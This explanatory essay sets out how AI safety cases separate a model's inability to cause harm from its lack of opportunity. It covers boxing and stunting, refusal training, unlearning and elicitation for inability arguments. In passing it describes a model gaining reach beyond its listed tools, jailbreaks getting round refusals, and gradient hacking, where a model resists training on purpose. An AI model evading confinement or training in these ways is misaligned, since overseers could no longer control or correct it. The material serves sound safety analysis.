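# Inability and lack of opportunity in arguments about AI deployment risk

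## What is the difference between lacking an ability and lacking the opportunity to use it?

Companies that build artificial intelligence sometimes have to argue that a model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, is safe enough to release. They can make an *inability claim*, which is that the model is too poor at some dangerous task to cause a given harm in any realistic setting, even with all restrictions removed. They can also make a *lack-of-opportunity claim*, which is that the model, however capable, cannot cause the harm in this deployment because something it would need, such as a tool, a connection or a permission, is missing or withheld. Developers use both in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The contrast is older than language models, since early writers on AI risk already distinguished "boxing" a system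 (confining it) from "stunting" it (limiting its abilities).

Suppose a firm uses an office assistant built on a language model and asks the engineers whether anybody could get it to send fraudulent emails, such as a false invoice to a customer in the finance director's name. The engineers answer that it can't do that. They might mean that the model lacks the ability, because it garbles the amounts and no customer would take its prose for the finance director's. Or they might mean that it lacks the opportunity. The model may write an excellent false invoice, but the assistant only displays text in a window and has no connection to a mail server.

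On the day of the decision the firm can treat the two answers alike. Six months later it may not be able to. If the supplier swaps in a better model, the bad prose disappears and the missing connection stays missing; if somebody adds a mail connector, the bad prose is all that still protects the customers. The evidence differs as well. Anyone who doubts the engineers about the prose has to coax the best possible false invoice out of the model and read it, whereas anyone who doubts them about the connection has to look at how the firm has set the product up. (A dishonest employee could also copy the text and send it from a private account, so the missing connection limits the assistant more than it limits the employee.)

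### General and specific ability

Philosophers have noticed the same ambiguity in human abilities. A concert pianist in a hotel room without a piano can play a Chopin nocturne in the sense that she learned it years ago and has not forgotten it, but in another sense she cannot, because she has no piano. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025) makes the same point with a tennis player. Her training gives her the *general* ability to serve, which she keeps even when she is miles from a court and has no racquet. She also has the *specific* ability when she is standing at the service line with a ball and racquet, because every prerequisite is then in place.

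The entry cites two sources for the distinction, Honoré's *Can and Can't* (1964), published in *Mind*, and Mele's *Agents' abilities*. Mele opens with an example from his own desk. He is able to golf, though he has not played for years, but he is not able to golf just now because his office is too small to hold a course. In *On General and Non-General Abilities*, Kittle (2022) lists "particular", "specific", "wide" and "all-in" among the names philosophers give to an ability that a person is in a position to exercise. He finds that many of the philosophers concerned would accept the same definition of it, namely a general ability together with the opportunity to use it.

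The term "all-in" comes from J. L. Austin, who noticed that "he can" sometimes ascribes an ability and leaves open whether he has the opportunity, sometimes ascribes an opportunity and leaves open whether he has the ability, and sometimes ascribes both. The all-in sense is the third, so an all-in "can" is false if either the ability or the opportunity is missing. "It can't send fraudulent emails" is therefore true of a bad writer with an email account, a good writer without one, and a bad writer without one, which is why the engineers' answer was so uninformative.

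Kadri Vihvelin's distinction between *narrow* and *wide* abilities fits software especially well, because a trained model can be copied exactly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person's narrow abilities depend only on her internal constitution, so two intrinsic duplicates must share them, while her wide abilities depend on her constitution and surroundings together. If two offices run exact copies of the same model, one behind a plain chat window and the other with access to the company's mail, the copies have the same narrow abilities but different wide ones. Vihvelin's distinction differs slightly from the one between general and specific abilities, because an agent who lacks a narrow ability at one moment may still have the general ability by having the narrow one at most other times.

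Kittle distinguishes two independent senses in which an ability can be general: having it implies nothing about one's present opportunities, or one can exercise it in a wide range of circumstances. He imagines Marvin, who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while he listens to one favourite song. Marvin still has the ability when no music is playing, although he can exercise it in very few conditions. Someone who tested him in silence, or with the wrong song, would not detect it. Similarly, a model might write a convincing false invoice only when its instructions include three genuine ones. A claim that the model is unable to write false invoices covers any realistic setting, so it has to cover settings where the instructions include those genuine invoices.

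### What it takes for a model to have a capability

Some of this may not apply to a program, because the encyclopedia entry reserves "ability" for agents and their actions. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin borrow from the philosophy of human ability without deciding whether models are agents. They observe that people already speak this way about things that plainly are not agents, as when a biologist says that certain enzymes are unable to digest fibrous proteins.

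Harding and Sharadin start from an old proposal called the conditional analysis, on which a person is able to do something if she would do it were she to try. Philosophers have found well-known problems with it as a complete theory. Harding and Sharadin's reason for wanting the conditional is practical, since success alone is not enough to show ability. They imagine a program that picks every next word at random. It has a minute chance of printing any text, including a correct proof or a perfect false invoice, but nobody would say it has the skill to write them. In a more ordinary case, a user types "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model correctly replies 57, but this is no evidence that it can add.

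On this account, a model is able to do a task if there are some background conditions under which, across many instances of the task, its output reliably succeeds when it is trying to do the task. The background conditions are the wording of the prompt, the settings that control how the model picks words, and the other software around the model. "Trying" means that the best explanation of the model's output is that it was attempting the task, and does not assume that the model has a will or an inner life.

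Harding and Sharadin also offer a test for whether an output counts as an attempt at a task: it should change when the evaluator changes something relevant to the task, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant. A model that is adding 23 and 34 should give a new answer if 23 is replaced by 24, but the same answer if "23 + 34" is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". The "output 57" reply fails because it stays at 57 whatever the numbers are. The evaluator discards every output that was not an attempt and counts successes among the rest. Harding and Sharadin advise caution about any verdict if few outputs remain. They concede that no behavioural test settles what best explains an output, and that researchers may sometimes have to look at the model's internal workings.

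Two features of the account matter for the firm with the office assistant. First, the model need only succeed under "some background conditions", so capability is a matter of competence rather than performance on a given day. A model that fails under one prompt might still succeed under another. Second, how reliably the model must succeed depends on the harm. Harding and Sharadin allow that for certain harmful outputs, a single situation in which the model produces them may be cause for concern. A model whose false invoices deceive one customer in fifty is bad at forgery by most standards, but it is still dangerous if it can send ten thousand of them.

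The account also covers deployments that prevent a model from using an ability. Suppose a company places a perfect filter between a model and its users, so that no harmful output gets through. Harding and Sharadin judge that the model keeps its generic ability but lacks a *deployment-specific* one. The filter has "masked" the ability, much as a person keeps the general ability to break a vase wrapped in thick bubble wrap but can't break it while it is wrapped. They add that real filters do not work perfectly.

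Specific ability is not always general ability plus opportunity, because a system can also have the specific ability without the general one. A model that has memorised the answers to a set of questions may lack the general skill the questions were meant to test, yet succeed every time in a deployment where no new question comes up. Similarly, a man who cannot in general tell Ming vases from forgeries can do so at his auction house if he remembers every vase it handles. An office assistant could be bad at writing fraudulent mail in general and still reproduce, word for word, the one invoice template that its firm's customers pay without reading.

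### Affordances, reach and permission

Writers on AI use the word *affordance* to describe opportunity more precisely. The psychologist J. J. Gibson introduced it for what things offer to those who might act on them, such as the walkability of a trail. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, apply it to the resources and opportunities an AI system has for affecting the world. Their standard example is internet access. They use affordances to define three sorts of capability.

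A system's *contextual* capabilities are the behaviours it could exhibit right now, with the affordances it has. Its *reachable* capabilities also include what it could do with further affordances that it could obtain from its current position. Its *absolute* capabilities are the behaviours it could exhibit given any hypothetical set of affordances, including ones it has no way of getting. Each set contains the one before it.

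Sharkey and colleagues illustrate absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities with examples. A trained chatbot in cold storage, loaded on no computer, has an absolute capability for conversation but not a contextual or reachable one. Similarly, a system that knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection has an absolute capability to browse but not a contextual one. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, might have been unable to add two six-digit numbers unaided. If it could browse the web, it could find a calculator page and add them there, so the addition was a reachable capability.

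The engineers' answer about the mail server doesn't account for reach. If the office assistant has no mail connection but does have a web browser, it might open a webmail account and send the invoice from there. Sending is then a reachable capability, though not a contextual one. A claim that a system lacks opportunity can't show that it is safe if the claim covers only the tools on the product's list, because the system can use those tools to get others.

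The calculator example also shows that competence and opportunity can't always be separated cleanly, because the calculator makes up for an arithmetical skill the model lacks rather than letting it use one it already had. Resources often do this. A weak writer, for example, becomes less weak when given a folder of genuine invoices to imitate. Absolute capability, as defined, includes everything a system could do with such help. Taken literally, the definition even includes help that would do the whole job, such as a professional forger on call. An inability claim therefore needs the word "realistic", so that it has to hold when the system has the calculator and the folder but need not hold when it has the forger.

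A system can have a tool without being free to use it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo Research, define *permissions* as a system's authorisations to exercise its capabilities through the affordances available to it. They class permissions, affordances and the deployment context (the intended use and the surrounding environment) as extrinsic factors, and capabilities and propensities as intrinsic ones. The office assistant might have a working mail connector, which is an affordance, but permission only to save drafts, or to send within the firm, or to send after an employee has clicked to approve.

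"Permission" can also mean only authorisation, and a claim that a system lacks opportunity cannot rest on this looser sense. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a preprint in which a robotics company proposes its own authorisation scheme, treats capability as a property of a system and permission as a relation between the system and its setting. It notes that being capable of administering medication does not give a robot the authority to do so, but a robot without that authority may still have access to the medicine. If the mail server rejects every message from the assistant to an outside address, the assistant lacks the opportunity to email customers. If the firm has only written "do not email customers" in the assistant's instructions, the assistant still has the opportunity, and safety depends on whether the model follows the instruction.

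### Refusal

An assistant that follows such an instruction, or that declines when an employee asks for a false invoice, gives the firm a reason for confidence besides inability and lack of opportunity. This reason is the assistant's *propensity*, which Sharkey and colleagues define as a system's tendency to express one behaviour over another. They cite GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, which usually politely refused requests for harmful content. The model could still produce such content, as users showed with "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's training to refuse.

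Developers usually produce such refusals through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and developers adjust the model towards the ones those people prefer. Harding and Sharadin give several reasons to think that this leaves the underlying abilities in place. It alters the model little compared with earlier training, the usual algorithms penalise large departures from the original model, a modest amount of further training undoes it, and suitable prompts circumvent it. In their terms, the conditional "if the model tries, it succeeds" remains as true as before, but the model tries less often. A refusal therefore doesn't count as an attempt, and under their protocol an evaluator would discard it before counting. If the assistant refuses a hundred requests out of a hundred, the firm learns something about how often it will write false invoices,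 but almost nothing about how good those invoices would be.

Harding and Sharadin raise a difficulty for their own view. Suppose refusal training worked so well that no prompt ever led the model to attempt hate speech. Most people would want to say that the training had removed the ability. Yet it might still be true that if the model tried, it would succeed, and on their account, the model then has an ability that nothing could bring out. They doubt that this conditional has a definite truth value in such a case. They also mention a repair from the literature on human ability, which requires that the agent have some action practically available to it that, if tried, would result in its doing the thing in question. The puzzle is a real philosophical one, but it matters less for a deployment decision, because a developer would first have to show that no prompt will ever work, and Harding and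 Sharadin themselves describe the case as hypothetical for now.

### Where the system ends

People disagree about where a model ends and its surroundings begin, and the same fact can support either an inability claim or a lack-of-opportunity claim depending on where the speaker draws the line.

Sharkey and colleagues describe a model that has no skill at attacking computer networks. Its developer then adds documentation for a piece of attack software to the system prompt, the text placed before a user's input. The model can learn from this documentation, so the product may now show dangerous skill. Sharkey and colleagues count the prompt as part of the system, so they would say that the system was previously unable to mount an attack and has now gained a capability. Someone who counts only the trained model would say that it has gained an opportunity, because it could already use such documentation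 but didn't have it. The same question arises with retrieval databases, which are stores of documents that software searches for relevant passages to add to the prompt. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers sometimes treat these databases as parameters of the model and sometimes as parameters of the wider system.

Harding and Sharadin define a language model narrowly, as the mathematical function fixed by its architecture and trained parameters. They treat everything else as background, including the procedure that picks the next word. They regard this choice as largely conventional, and suggest that a feature belongs to the model to the extent that evaluators hold it fixed in every evaluation. On this view, further training produces a new model, but if very little training is enough to produce a skill, that is indirect evidence that the old model had the skill too. Carro, Mester and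 colleagues (2025) make a similar division in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* when they describe how to report a test. They include a system's architecture, parameters and version in its identity conditions, and its plugins, settings and computing budget in its operational context.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a framework from Singapore's government technology agency and a university there, uses "capabilities" to mean the actions that a system can carry out by itself with the tools and resources it has. One of these is official communication, which includes publishing messages on an organisation's behalf without human oversight. By this definition, an assistant with no mail connection or other channel lacks the capability, however well it writes invoices. That usage suits the framework's purpose, which is to help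 organisations decide which controls a given product needs. But a reader who applies the phrase "lacks the capability" to the model itself will wrongly conclude that the model lacks a skill, when the system only lacks a connection.

There is no single correct boundary around a system, but a wide one makes a claim of inability harder to rely on, because everything inside it has to stay as it was when the claim was made. Sharkey and colleagues accept this for the system prompt, and say that changing a deployed model's prompt could alter its capabilities enough to warrant a new audit. If the firm counts its shared folder of documents as part of the assistant, every employee who saves a file there changes the system. It seems better to include only what cannot change without a new release, and to treat the folder, the connector and the standing instructions as circumstances. The claim about the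 model then lasts longer, and the claim about circumstances shows what someone has to keep monitoring.

### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows why an identical verdict can hide such different prospects. The numbers here are invented. Let the chance that an occasion ends in harm be the product of three factors:

chance of harm = competence × opportunity × use

*Use* is the chance that the model attempts the harmful task, whether or not a person asks it to. *Opportunity* is the chance that the deployment supplies what the attempt requires, given that the model makes one. *Competence* is the chance that the attempt succeeds, given that everything it requires is supplied. Because each factor is conditional on the ones before it, their product is the chance that the model attempts the task, has what it needs, and succeeds.

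In one firm, the assistant has full access to mail and a dishonest employee is certain to have it try a false invoice, but only one such invoice in fifty would deceive a customer. In a second firm, the assistant's invoices would deceive everyone, but its mail connection is off for all employees except the one in fifty for whom a configuration error leaves it on. In a third, the assistant is capable and has full access, but it refuses forty-nine requests in fifty. If the supplier then releases a mail connector and half the staff who lacked a connection switch it on, the share of employees in the second firm who can send mail through the assistant rises from one in fifty to about half.

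| Ground for the verdict | Competence | Opportunity | Use | Chance of harm | After the new connector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Lack of opportunity | 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Refusal | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Before the connector arrives, the firms all face the same level of risk. Afterwards, the firm that relied on the missing connection faces twenty-five times the risk it had accepted, with exactly the same model. The risk doesn't change for the firm whose model writes badly, because its opportunity was already at 1. That firm's risk rises when the supplier installs a model that writes better, raising competence to 0.5, a change that doesn't affect the firm with the missing connection. Similarly, a jailbreak that spreads among the staff raises the risk for the firm that counted on refusals.

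Few real deployments rely on a single factor to keep risk low. If competence is 0.1 and opportunity is 0.2, their product is again 0.02, and a connector that raises opportunity to 0.5 increases the risk only to 0.05. When both factors are fairly low, there is some protection against an increase in either.

The multiplication works only if one factor can change while the others stay fixed, and tools tend to change several. Suppose the new connector also gives the model that writes badly access to the finance director's past correspondence. The model can now copy her phrases, and its competence might rise from 0.02 to 0.2. Employees who would never have bothered with a chat window may also be tempted by a product that can send messages. If competence does rise, the 0.02 in the table's first row was never a sound basis for an inability claim. An office assistant could realistically have access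 to an archive of old mail, so the engineers should have measured the model's invoices with that access.

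## How did early writers separate confining an AI from weakening it?

Writers on AI risk distinguished confining an AI from weakening it years before companies sold AI office assistants. They asked how people who built a machine far more intelligent than themselves could stop it from doing harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known list of answers in *Superintelligence* (2014). Some of them, which he calls *motivation selection*, give the machine aims that suit its makers. The others, which he calls *capability control*, limit what it can do, whatever its aims are. He describes four methods of capability control: boxing, incentive methods, stunting and tripwires.

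The term "capability control" obscures the difference between ability and opportunity. It means limiting what an AI can do, and "can" here has Austin's "all-in" sense, which requires both ability and opportunity. The AI's makers can therefore protect themselves by removing either one.

*Boxing* removes opportunity by limiting the channels through which a system affects the world, and often those through which the world reaches the system. John Danaher, who summarised Bostrom's chapter for IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), pictures a machine with a sensor that takes in information, a processor that transforms it, and an actuator that acts on the result, for example by displaying text or trading shares. A box restricts the sensor and the actuator. The makers might seal the machine in a container with very few actuators, or restrict the flow of information. At the extreme,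 they would type questions on a teletype and the machine could answer only "yes" or "no". The processor remains just as capable, so anyone who relies on a box is making a lack-of-opportunity claim.

*Stunting* acts on the processor by limiting the machine's faculties or its access to information. Danaher's examples are slow hardware, less memory and restricted data. This corresponds roughly to an inability claim, since the machine is supposed to be too slow, dull or ignorant to do the harm. The match is only rough because some of these limits lie outside the model.

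Incentive methods leave the machine able and free to do harm, but arrange its surroundings so that harm would not serve its goals. Bostrom imagines a machine that wants only secret strings of numbers, which its keepers give it one at a time. The first string provides 99% of all the utility (the quantity it tries to maximise) that it could ever have, the second provides 99% of what remains, and so on. All the later strings together are therefore worth about a hundredth as much as the next one, so the machine has little reason to risk the next string for a long-range plan to collect more. Bostrom argues that the machine will always obey if it believes that disobedience carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next string and obedience less than 1%. Danaher finds it confusing to class this method as capability control, because it seems to overlap with motivation selection. In the arithmetic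 of the office assistant, incentives lower *use*, so they support neither an inability claim nor a lack-of-opportunity claim.

A tripwire is a check that leads the makers to shut the project down if it is triggered, but it doesn't limit the AI before then. Bostrom distinguishes tripwires for behaviour, ability and content. Behavioural tripwires detect attempts to breach the box, so they support the claim that the AI lacks the opportunity to cause harm. Ability tripwires are regular tests for new skills or unusually fast improvement, and they warn the makers that a claim of inability will soon be false. Content tripwires monitor the machine's internal processing for suspicious changes, such as changes in how it represents its final values.

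### Earlier versions

The philosopher David Chalmers had drawn a similar distinction in 2010 between *internal* constraints, which concern how an AI is built, and *external* ones, which concern its relations with people. One internal constraint he mentioned was to build a machine that answers questions or carries out set tasks but has no goals of its own. He thought such a machine might be safer and could be a useful first step, but he expected the arrangement to be unstable because somebody would eventually build AIs without the limitation. He spent most of his discussion of internal constraints on values instead.

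His main external constraint was to develop AIs inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak out. He called this ideal the "leakproof singularity", where "singularity" means a runaway growth in machine intelligence. He concluded that it was impossible or at least pointless, because people cannot use a system they cannot observe, and observing it lets information out.

Chalmers grouped a machine's faculties with its values, as internal matters, and treated confinement as external. Bostrom instead grouped faculties with confinement and treated values separately. A developer defending a deployment needs to keep all three apart. Chalmers came close to doing so elsewhere in his essay, when he asked why a capacity for creating greater intelligence might exist but never be exercised. He divided the possible reasons into motivational and situational ones, which resemble propensity and opportunity.

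*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) took up Chalmers's problem. Yampolskiy defined what he called the AI confinement problem, analysed existing solutions and proposed a protocol for a more secure environment. He claimed only that the protocol might delay the machine's harmful effects while people benefited from it.

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined an "Oracle AI", a confined system that acts in the world only by answering questions, in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They found that even this narrow approach raises considerable difficulties. An Oracle can be as intelligent as its makers like, because the limit is on its output. Chalmers's question-answering machine looks much the same to the person using it, but he listed it as an internal constraint because it has no goals. Giving both machines access to email would remove the Oracle's protection, while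 Chalmers's machine would still have no goal of its own to pursue by email.

### What boxing and stunting cost

A box fails if its makers leave even one channel open, so they need a complete list of channels. Danaher reports Bostrom's worry that physical containment could have subtle vulnerabilities and give its makers a false sense of security. Bostrom also thought perfect isolation virtually impossible, because any interaction with a human compromises it. Brian Clegg did not agree that containment would be so hard. *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, quotes his review, in which he liked most of Bostrom's book but thought it paid too little attention to simply cutting off the power.

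Closing any channel also makes the machine less useful. Without a mail connector, the office assistant can't send any invoices, whether false or genuine.

Stunting has a similar drawback. In Danaher's account, Bostrom presents a dilemma. If the makers stunt the machine too much, it becomes another piece of dumb software, and if they stunt it too little, it is clever enough to overcome its handicap. This treats ability as a single quantity that the makers can raise or lower. *Superintelligence 13* raises the question of whether the right amount of stunting becomes easier or harder to find when an AI has many capabilities at different levels. The answer surely depends on how closely the dangerous skill is tied to the useful ones. An office assistant that knows nothing about viruses can still draft letters, so its makers lose little by withholding that knowledge. But an assistant needs the same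 skill to write a good genuine invoice as to write a convincing false one, and nobody would buy an assistant that lacked it.

The reading guide also objects more generally that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence until someone less careful builds an unconstrained one. It adds that this may be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI might be nearly as useful as an uncontrolled one or might help people reach a more stable situation. The fact that a limit only buys time is less of a problem for a company deciding whether to deploy a system. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as covering a "deployment window", a stated period after which somebody has to assess the system again, so a limit is sufficient if it holds for that period.

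### Withheld information

Bostrom classifies restrictions on data as stunting, such as allowing a machine to process only facts about peptide chemistry. Danaher notes that this seems to overlap with informational containment, which is a form of boxing, and a commenter on the reading guide listed limits on sensory input as both stunting and boxing. Chalmers had earlier treated such restrictions as part of confinement. He wrote that to approach a leakproof world, people must stop information about themselves from leaking in as well as stop systems from leaking out.

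There is a reason to count withheld information as weakening, as Bostrom does. A mind with little information reasons less well, and its ignorance looks more like low ability than confinement. But people can usually supply a document at least as easily as a tool. An employee can paste three genuine invoices into the office assistant's chat window faster than they can install a mail connector. If the engineers' confidence depends on the assistant never having seen such invoices, they are making a claim about opportunity, even though the lack of examples shows up as bad writing.

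A developer can withhold information from a language model during training or during use. A folder that the model cannot open while it is in use is a circumstance of the deployment. Leaving documents out of the training data, as researchers have done in experiments on filtering out dangerous knowledge, creates a gap in the model's parameters. That gap limits the model's ability only to the extent that supplying the documents during use fails to restore the performance. A single line of text can fully supply a supplier's bank details, while a few sample letters only partly convey a director's manner of writing. If the model lacks a skill that takes long practice, even a large number of documents may not restore it.

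Bostrom also suspected that restricting an AI's data might be a weaker safeguard than it appeared. Facts in one field can bear on another in ways that people do not foresee, and a powerful enough mind might work out much of what its keepers had left out. A classification based on competence and opportunity therefore cannot treat the two as independent, because a more capable model needs fewer documents to do the same thing. If the supplier replaces the assistant's model with a better one, withholding the same folder protects the firm less.

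### Unlearning

*Unlearning* is the attempt to remove particular knowledge or skills from a model after training, usually by training it further. Clymer and colleagues list it among their examples of control, along with isolation and monitoring, although one would expect it to count as stunting and so to support an inability claim. Two of their four types of safety argument concern what AI systems are capable of: inability arguments, which have to hold in any realistic setting, and control arguments, which also depend on measures in the system's environment.

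There is a case for treating unlearning as a control measure, even though it changes the model's parameters and leaves its environment alone. In a control argument, the developer imposes a restriction and then has to show that neither users nor the AI systems can evade it. Unlearning is a restriction of that kind. A model with a web browser might look up what it has unlearned, so the argument also needs a premise about what the model can read, which concerns its environment.

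The case against classifying unlearning as control starts from how Clymer and colleagues structure inability arguments. The system must fail at proxy tasks even after the developer has fine-tuned it (trained it further) on them, and there must be good reason to think that fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has. If an unlearned model still fails under those conditions, and also fails with the relevant documents in front of it, it seems perverse to call the result control, because how a developer produced a weakness should not decide how it is classified. Harding and Sharadin's reasoning about further training implies that a skill that returns after very little training was probably never lost. On this view, unlearning can support a claim of either inability or control, and the only way to tell which is to try to restore the skill.

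### Does the limit travel with the model?

These cases suggest asking whether a limit would remain if somebody copied the model's trained parameters to a computer at another company. Clumsy prose would remain, but the lack of a mail connector would not carry over. The question is appealing because it excludes every local circumstance at once, including those that nobody had thought to list.

Bostrom's classification needs correcting in at least one case, slow hardware, which is a standard example of stunting. That label suits a machine pictured as a single physical object, but a language model's parameters are a file, and the next owner may have faster computers. Slow hardware therefore doesn't weaken the model itself. Clymer and colleagues also wouldn't count it as inability, since their inability arguments have to hold even if the system were running on unmonitored servers with substantial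 computing resources.

But some limits are copied with a model even though they don't limit its ability. Refusal training is stored in the parameters, yet it mostly changes what the model attempts. A gap in the training data also carries over, but the new owner can close it by supplying the missing documents. Even a box can be copied with the program it confines. *Superintelligence 13* mentions a proposal for a cryptographic box by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI safety. In one version of the idea, the program runs in encrypted form, so anyone who copied it without the key would be unable to read its output.

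We therefore also need to ask whether the model would still fail after the move, even if it tried and its new owner gave it whatever documents, computers and further training an owner could realistically provide.

| Limit | Does it travel? | Does it survive realistic help? | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy prose | Yes | Yes, if the model still writes badly with genuine invoices to imitate and after further training | Inability |
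| No mail connector | No | No | Lack of opportunity |
| Slow hardware | No | No | Lack of opportunity |
| Facts left out of training | Yes | No, if ordinary documents contain them | Lack of opportunity |
| Unlearned skill | Yes, in the altered copy | Only if documents and further training fail to restore it | Either, depending on the result |
| Refusal training | Yes | No, since modest further training undoes it | Neither |
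| Encrypted program | Yes | No, if the owner can obtain the key | Lack of opportunity |

The entry for unlearning mentions the altered copy because the developer may have kept the original, and a claim about the altered copy is not evidence about the original.

Even with its second part, the question does not always identify a limit inside the model. Suppose a customer pays only invoices that quote a number she has memorised and never written down. The model cannot deceive her in this firm or any other, and no realistic owner could supply the number. The claim that the model is unable to cause this harm would be true, but it would depend on the customer's habits, not on the model's parameters, and would stop being true if she put the number in an email.

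## What evidence shows that a model is unable to do something dangerous?

A single convincing false invoice is enough to show that the office assistant can write one. Showing that it can't is harder, because the engineers have to try many ways of getting a convincing invoice out of it, fail every time, and then explain why nobody else would do better. Clymer and colleagues say the same of AI systems in general, since a developer can easily demonstrate a dangerous capability, but a failed test may not show everything the system can do.

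Part of the asymmetry is statistical. Suppose one in fifty of the assistant's false invoices would deceive a customer. If the engineers try only fifty, there is about a 36% chance (0.98 to the power of 50) that all of them fail and the engineers miss the ability. They would need 149 failures in a row to conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below one in fifty. As a rule of thumb, if *n* independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/*n*. After a thousand failures, the rate could therefore still be as high as about 0.3%, or thirty deceived customers in ten thousand attempts.

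This limit holds only for the conditions of the test, so a thousand more trials with a poor prompt won't show how the assistant writes with a good one. The engineers need a separate argument that their test brought out the model's best performance. Researchers call the effort to bring out that performance *elicitation*.

### From strategies to proxy tasks

According to Clymer and colleagues, an inability argument begins with a red team, a group of people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The team lists strategies by which users or the AI systems themselves could cause the harm if nobody restricted the systems. For the office assistant, the red team would ignore the missing mail connector and imagine a thief running the model on his own computer with a stolen archive of invoices.

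Some strategies, such as developing a biological weapon, are too dangerous to test directly. The red team therefore designs *proxy tasks*, which are safe tasks chosen so that a system that fails them must also be unable to carry out the strategy. For bioweapon development, Clymer and colleagues suggest the task of scoring above 50% on a set of questions about the subject. For a system that might earn money and copy itself across the internet, they suggest using a browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs.

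Failing a proxy task is evidence that a system lacks a dangerous ability, but passing one isn't evidence that it has that ability. A system that can open an account, for example, may be unable to do anything profitable with it. If the system passes, the developer can no longer use the task to argue that the system is safe, but hasn't learned that it is dangerous. The proxy also has to test something that the dangerous strategy requires. If a criminal could open the account himself and give the system the password, the system's failure to open one would be weak evidence of safety.

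### Training the system to pass

The system has to fail the proxy tasks even after the developer has trained it to succeed. Red teamers can carry out the tasks themselves and fine-tune the system on records of what they did. Clymer and colleagues regard this method, *supervised fine-tuning*, as the gold standard for inability arguments. Failure after reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, is weaker evidence because the method does not directly encourage intelligent exploration, and a model that never succeeds at a task receives no reward to learn from.

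The argument also depends on such training working, and Clymer and colleagues give several reasons why it might not. The system may be able to do the task in a way that differs from the demonstrations. The optimisation may fail, or the demonstrations may be too few or too similar. A sufficiently advanced system might resist the training on purpose, which researchers call "gradient hacking". Clymer and colleagues concede that researchers do not yet understand these conditions well.

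This looks like the weakest premise, since poor elicitation and a real lack of ability produce the same low score. A developer could gain some reassurance by checking whether its elicitation training recovers a skill that it knows a model has but does not normally display.

### Staying unable

A model can also gain a dangerous ability during the deployment window. Clymer and colleagues imagine a system that at first can't help anyone develop biological weapons, but infers the missing steps after training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors. If the developer has published the model's parameters, other people can add the skill deliberately. Developers can keep testing the system after release, or forecast its capabilities from the computing power used in training. Continued testing helps only if the developer can still withdraw the model, which it can't do once somebody has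 stolen the parameters. An inability argument that relies on continued testing therefore also relies on keeping the parameters secure, even though it was meant to hold with all restrictions removed.

The last premise is that the red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and AI systems it stands in for. A red team will miss some strategies, so the developer has to work out who the attackers might be, what resources they have and how motivated they are. Some attackers may be highly qualified. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). A red team without comparable training might miss strategies that those scientists would find.

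Attackers may also build better software around the model than the red team did. Clymer and colleagues note that having a model reason step by step before it answers, known as chain-of-thought, substantially increased what existing models could do. They doubt that a red team will find the best such technique for a given task.

### The margin of safety

Developers can allow for these gaps by showing that a system is far from having the dangerous capability. Clymer and colleagues call this distance a *margin of safety*. To measure it, a developer tests the system on component tasks and on easier versions of the full task. If a system can solve only the second-easiest task in a series ending with an autonomous cyberattack, the margin is the difference in difficulty between that task and the attack. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, is so weak that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but Clymer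 and colleagues say it is hard to rule out that later modifications would make even a system this weak dangerous.

Anthropic (2026) gives a more recent example on its Transparency Hub, which summarises tests of its models. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, scored 55.8% on an internal test built from engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to substitute for its research staff would reach 85%. The 29-point gap is reassuring only if it is larger than what better elicitation could add. The margin would be ample if a better harness (the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts) typically raised scores on this test by five points, but there would be no margin if it could raise them by thirty.

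The margin by which models fall short of dangerous capabilities tends to shrink as models improve. Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as strong when the margin is large, but expect them to work poorly for very capable systems. They reason that a system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous capabilities.

### A template for cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows what a complete inability argument about cyberattacks might look like. The argument starts with the claim that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then breaks it into more and more specific claims until test results can support them directly.

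They first divide attacks into conventional and novel ones. Nobody can list novel attacks in advance, so the developer has to monitor the system for them after release and be ready to take it offline. This part of the case therefore relies on the developer's promise to respond rather than on evidence of inability.

For conventional attacks, the developer writes *risk models*, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the system to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the system cannot enable this person to perform as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", a more skilled class of attacker.

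Developers need to examine at least the easiest risk models. The reasoning is that a system that can't help with basic attacks is unlikely to pose a serious danger elsewhere. This assumes that the same tasks are difficult for models and people, which may not be true. A model might be useless to a beginner who can't install the necessary software but still find a flaw that an expert missed.

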